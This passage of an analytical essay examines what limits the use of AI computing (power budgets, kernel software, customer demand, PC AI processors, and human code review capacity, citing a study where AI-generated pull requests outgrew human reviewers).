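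If operators could eliminate that 10% loss, the share left for AI work would rise from 70% to 80%, and output would rise by about 14%. Part of the loss depends on human skill, because people configure the racks and write the software that restarts failed jobs. Evans's figures are weaker evidence than measurements from a named cluster, because they are round numbers and come from a company working with Vertiv, a maker of power equipment, to sell more efficient data centres. But the developers of the Beam language model lost a similar share of their output, about 14%, to restarts.

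Better planning can also fit more chips into the same power supply. OpenAI's Jalapeño chip is rated at 700 watts, but OpenAI measured no more than 550 watts of sustained power on the models it tested. An operator who reserves 550 watts per chip instead of 700 can run 27% more chips, but must be able to slow them down if a heavier workload makes them all draw more at once. According to Jon Peddie Research's *Rubin Makes Inference a Rack Problem*, Nvidia sells software that does this and says it lets operators install up to 40% more GPUs within the same power budget. Output would probably rise by less than 40%, because that figure is Nvidia's best case and the GPUs would run at energy-saving settings.

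### Where programmers still make a difference

Programmers can sometimes achieve much more than these percentages, especially on a new chip. OpenAI ran its published Jalapeño tests without speculative decoding, in which a small model guesses tokens and the main model checks them. Shan and colleagues estimate that this technique cuts the cost per token by a factor of three to five. This well-known method could therefore make the same chip several times as useful once a person or an AI agent has written and tuned the code. The gain should be smaller when a chip serves many users at once, because its arithmetic units then have less spare capacity for checking guesses.

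Even Nvidia seems to need many months to prepare software for a new chip. It completed the Rubin design in October 2025, a month before OpenAI completed Jalapeño. By late August 2026, the only early results that Shan and colleagues had seen came from samples at the cloud company CoreWeave, and Nvidia had not let them run their own public benchmark. They take this as a sign that the software was immature, though Nvidia could have had other reasons. Immature software would be consistent with the experience of FlashAttention's developers, who needed well over a year to adapt it to Blackwell.

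A shortage of expert programmers is still less of a problem than a shortage of power, because everyone with the same chip can copy a good program. If a small team makes a common operation 5% faster, every data centre that spends all its time on that operation gains as much as it would from 5% more power. The team has to do the work only once, whereas an electrical transformer serves only one site. Most companies therefore don't need their own kernel experts unless they have unusual models or unfamiliar chips. AI agents are also beginning to do some of these experts' work.

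### Can people find enough uses?

There is little sign in data centres that chips have become more powerful than people can find uses for, which is what some people mean when they say that skill limits the use of chips. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said in July 2026 that capacity would fall short of demand that year and probably the next. Customers had signed contracts for $496 billion of future AWS services, up from $364 billion three months earlier. That is almost three years of business at the latest quarterly sales of $42.2 billion.

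Microsoft and OpenAI both describe a shortage of computing power. It has held back Microsoft's cloud business, Azure, for years, yet Azure's sales grew 48% in the year to September 2026, according to NDTV Profit's *Microsoft's Surging Cloud Sales Show AI Spending Paying Off*. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Nadella sets a condition for the AI boom on CNN* that Microsoft supplies chips to its own assistant, Copilot, before Azure's customers. OpenAI's head of hardware, Richard Ho, said the company needs so much computing itself that he can't imagine when it could sell its Jalapeño chip to others (Axios, *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance*). Google's models process almost 32 billion tokens a minute, four times as many as a year earlier, according to ynet's *אלפבית פספסה התחזיות לרבעון ושרפה מזומנים בקצב גבוה*.

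These figures show that customers want the computing at current prices, but not that they put it to good use. Some of the money comes from AI companies that are spending heavily to grow. In one quarter, Microsoft received $10 billion from its arrangements with OpenAI, about 11% of its sales. The AWS manager who described the shortage of electricians also reportedly called the AI business "deeply negative" in free cash flow, the money left after investment, and expected it to stay that way for a couple more years. If investors became less willing to fund this spending, demand could fall and some chips might sit idle for lack of paying customers.

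Surveys of ordinary companies give a less enthusiastic picture. In July 2026, 22% of American firms told the Census Bureau that they used AI, and in August McKinsey found that the share of firms reporting any effect on profit from it had stayed at 37%. Neither figure measures how much people use chips. The Census figure counts a shop where one employee asks a chatbot for help the same as a bank that runs thousands of GPUs. Profit can stay flat at a company that uses a lot of computing, for instance because its competitors do too and prices fall, and a company may profit from a program that needs hardly any computing. AI developers also use a large share of the chips but make up a tiny minority of the firms in both surveys.

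### Chips in personal computers

Personal computers seem a better place than data centres to look for unused capability. Many new ones contain a processor designed for AI, which works only when the owner runs a program written for it. Suppose someone uses such a program for five minutes of an eight-hour day. The processor is busy for about 1% of that time, and nobody else can use it for the rest, whereas a data-centre chip can work for someone else when one user stops typing. Low use in a PC wouldn't prove that its owner lacks ideas or skill, because the owner may need the processor only occasionally.

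Software is a more plausible limit here. Developers have little reason to write programs for AI processors that few customers own, and with few such programs available, customers have little reason to pay extra for the processors. Device makers are trying to change this. In October 2026, Microsoft announced the Surface Ultra, a laptop with Nvidia AI chips that will cost more than $2,500. The Straits Times' *Microsoft beats expectations fuelled by Azure cloud business* describes it as part of a wider effort to run more AI on people's own devices, including offline.

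Microsoft's revenue from devices and from Windows licences sold to PC makers fell 22% in the year to September, while Azure's grew 48%. The Daily Upside's *Microsoft Remains the Adult in the AI Room* attributes the fall to higher prices, which it traces to AI companies' demand for memory. Data centres and PCs compete for some of the same production capacity, so the shortage that limits data centres also makes PCs more expensive. The fall therefore doesn't necessarily mean that people don't want AI in their PCs. Sales figures also don't show how often people use the AI processors they already own. Activity logs from a large sample of PCs could show this, especially if they distinguished PCs without suitable software from those whose owners had it but didn't use it.

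### When AI writes more than people can check

A company can have enough chips, power and good programs and still be unable to use all the output, because people have to decide whether to trust it. Software companies reached this point before chip companies. The best evidence is *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), a study of one mid-sized firm from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the firm's chief technology officer asked engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they completed within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which a colleague normally reviews before it takes effect.

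The average developer went from 21 pull requests a month to 44. The company produced 3.1 times as many pull requests but had only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer had about twice as much to do. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to 84%. The share with at least one comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%.

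In absolute terms, people reviewed more changes than before. If the total number of changes grew 3.1-fold, the number with a human review grew about 2.4-fold, the number with a human comment about 1.7-fold, and the number that no person reviewed roughly ninefold. Developers did not withdraw faulty changes more often, so there is no sign of a sudden drop in quality. He and colleagues warn that this measure misses many defects, as well as problems that make code harder to maintain later. They regard the firm's gains as an upper bound for the industry because it had many new projects and gave its developers unlimited AI budgets.

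The same study provides a rare measurement of how output rose with AI use. Between July 2025 and April 2026, monthly spending on Claude Code, the firm's main AI tool, rose about twentyfold, from $42 to $856 per developer, while the number of pull requests per developer rose 1.7-fold. Spending is only a rough guide to computing, and the median size of a change also grew, from 35 lines to 61 over a slightly longer period. Still, the firm seems to have got much less additional output from its later spending than from its earlier spending. It easily found uses for the computing, but those uses may have been worth less and less.

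Other data support this. Faros AI, a vendor that collects data from software teams, studied over 10,000 developers in 2025. Teams that used AI heavily merged 98% more pull requests, but reviews took 91% longer and the teams completed only 21% more tasks. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026), which reports these figures, explains them with the factory management principle that speeding up one step doesn't raise output if a later step is the bottleneck.

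At the firm that He and colleagues studied, though, output did rise, because the firm let more changes through without human review. The limit there was partly how much unreviewed work the firm chose to accept. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) describes wide disagreement among companies and developers on this question. One company, StrongDM, instructs its AI agents that people must not review the code, while other developers insist that a person should always have the final say.

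Automated review also uses chips. When the firm gave some of its human reviewers' work to AI, the shortage of reviewers' time increased its demand for computing. So even if people become the bottleneck in writing software, data centres won't necessarily have idle chips. Much of their other work, such as answering search queries, needs no reviewer's approval.

Chip companies are less free than software companies to skip human checks, because they can't reverse a mistake within minutes, as software companies often can. AI-written kernels are closer to ordinary software, since engineers can replace one that fails. Human review is therefore more likely to slow the design of new chips than the use of existing ones.

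If AI made chips easier to design, people would also have more designs to choose from. Suppose agents produce 100 plausible chip designs a month, but a company's architects can study only five properly and the company can afford to manufacture only one. Faster agents would then help little unless an automatic score cut the list to five. The architects would have to trust that score, and AlphaChip's proxy cost shows that a score can rank the best layout last.
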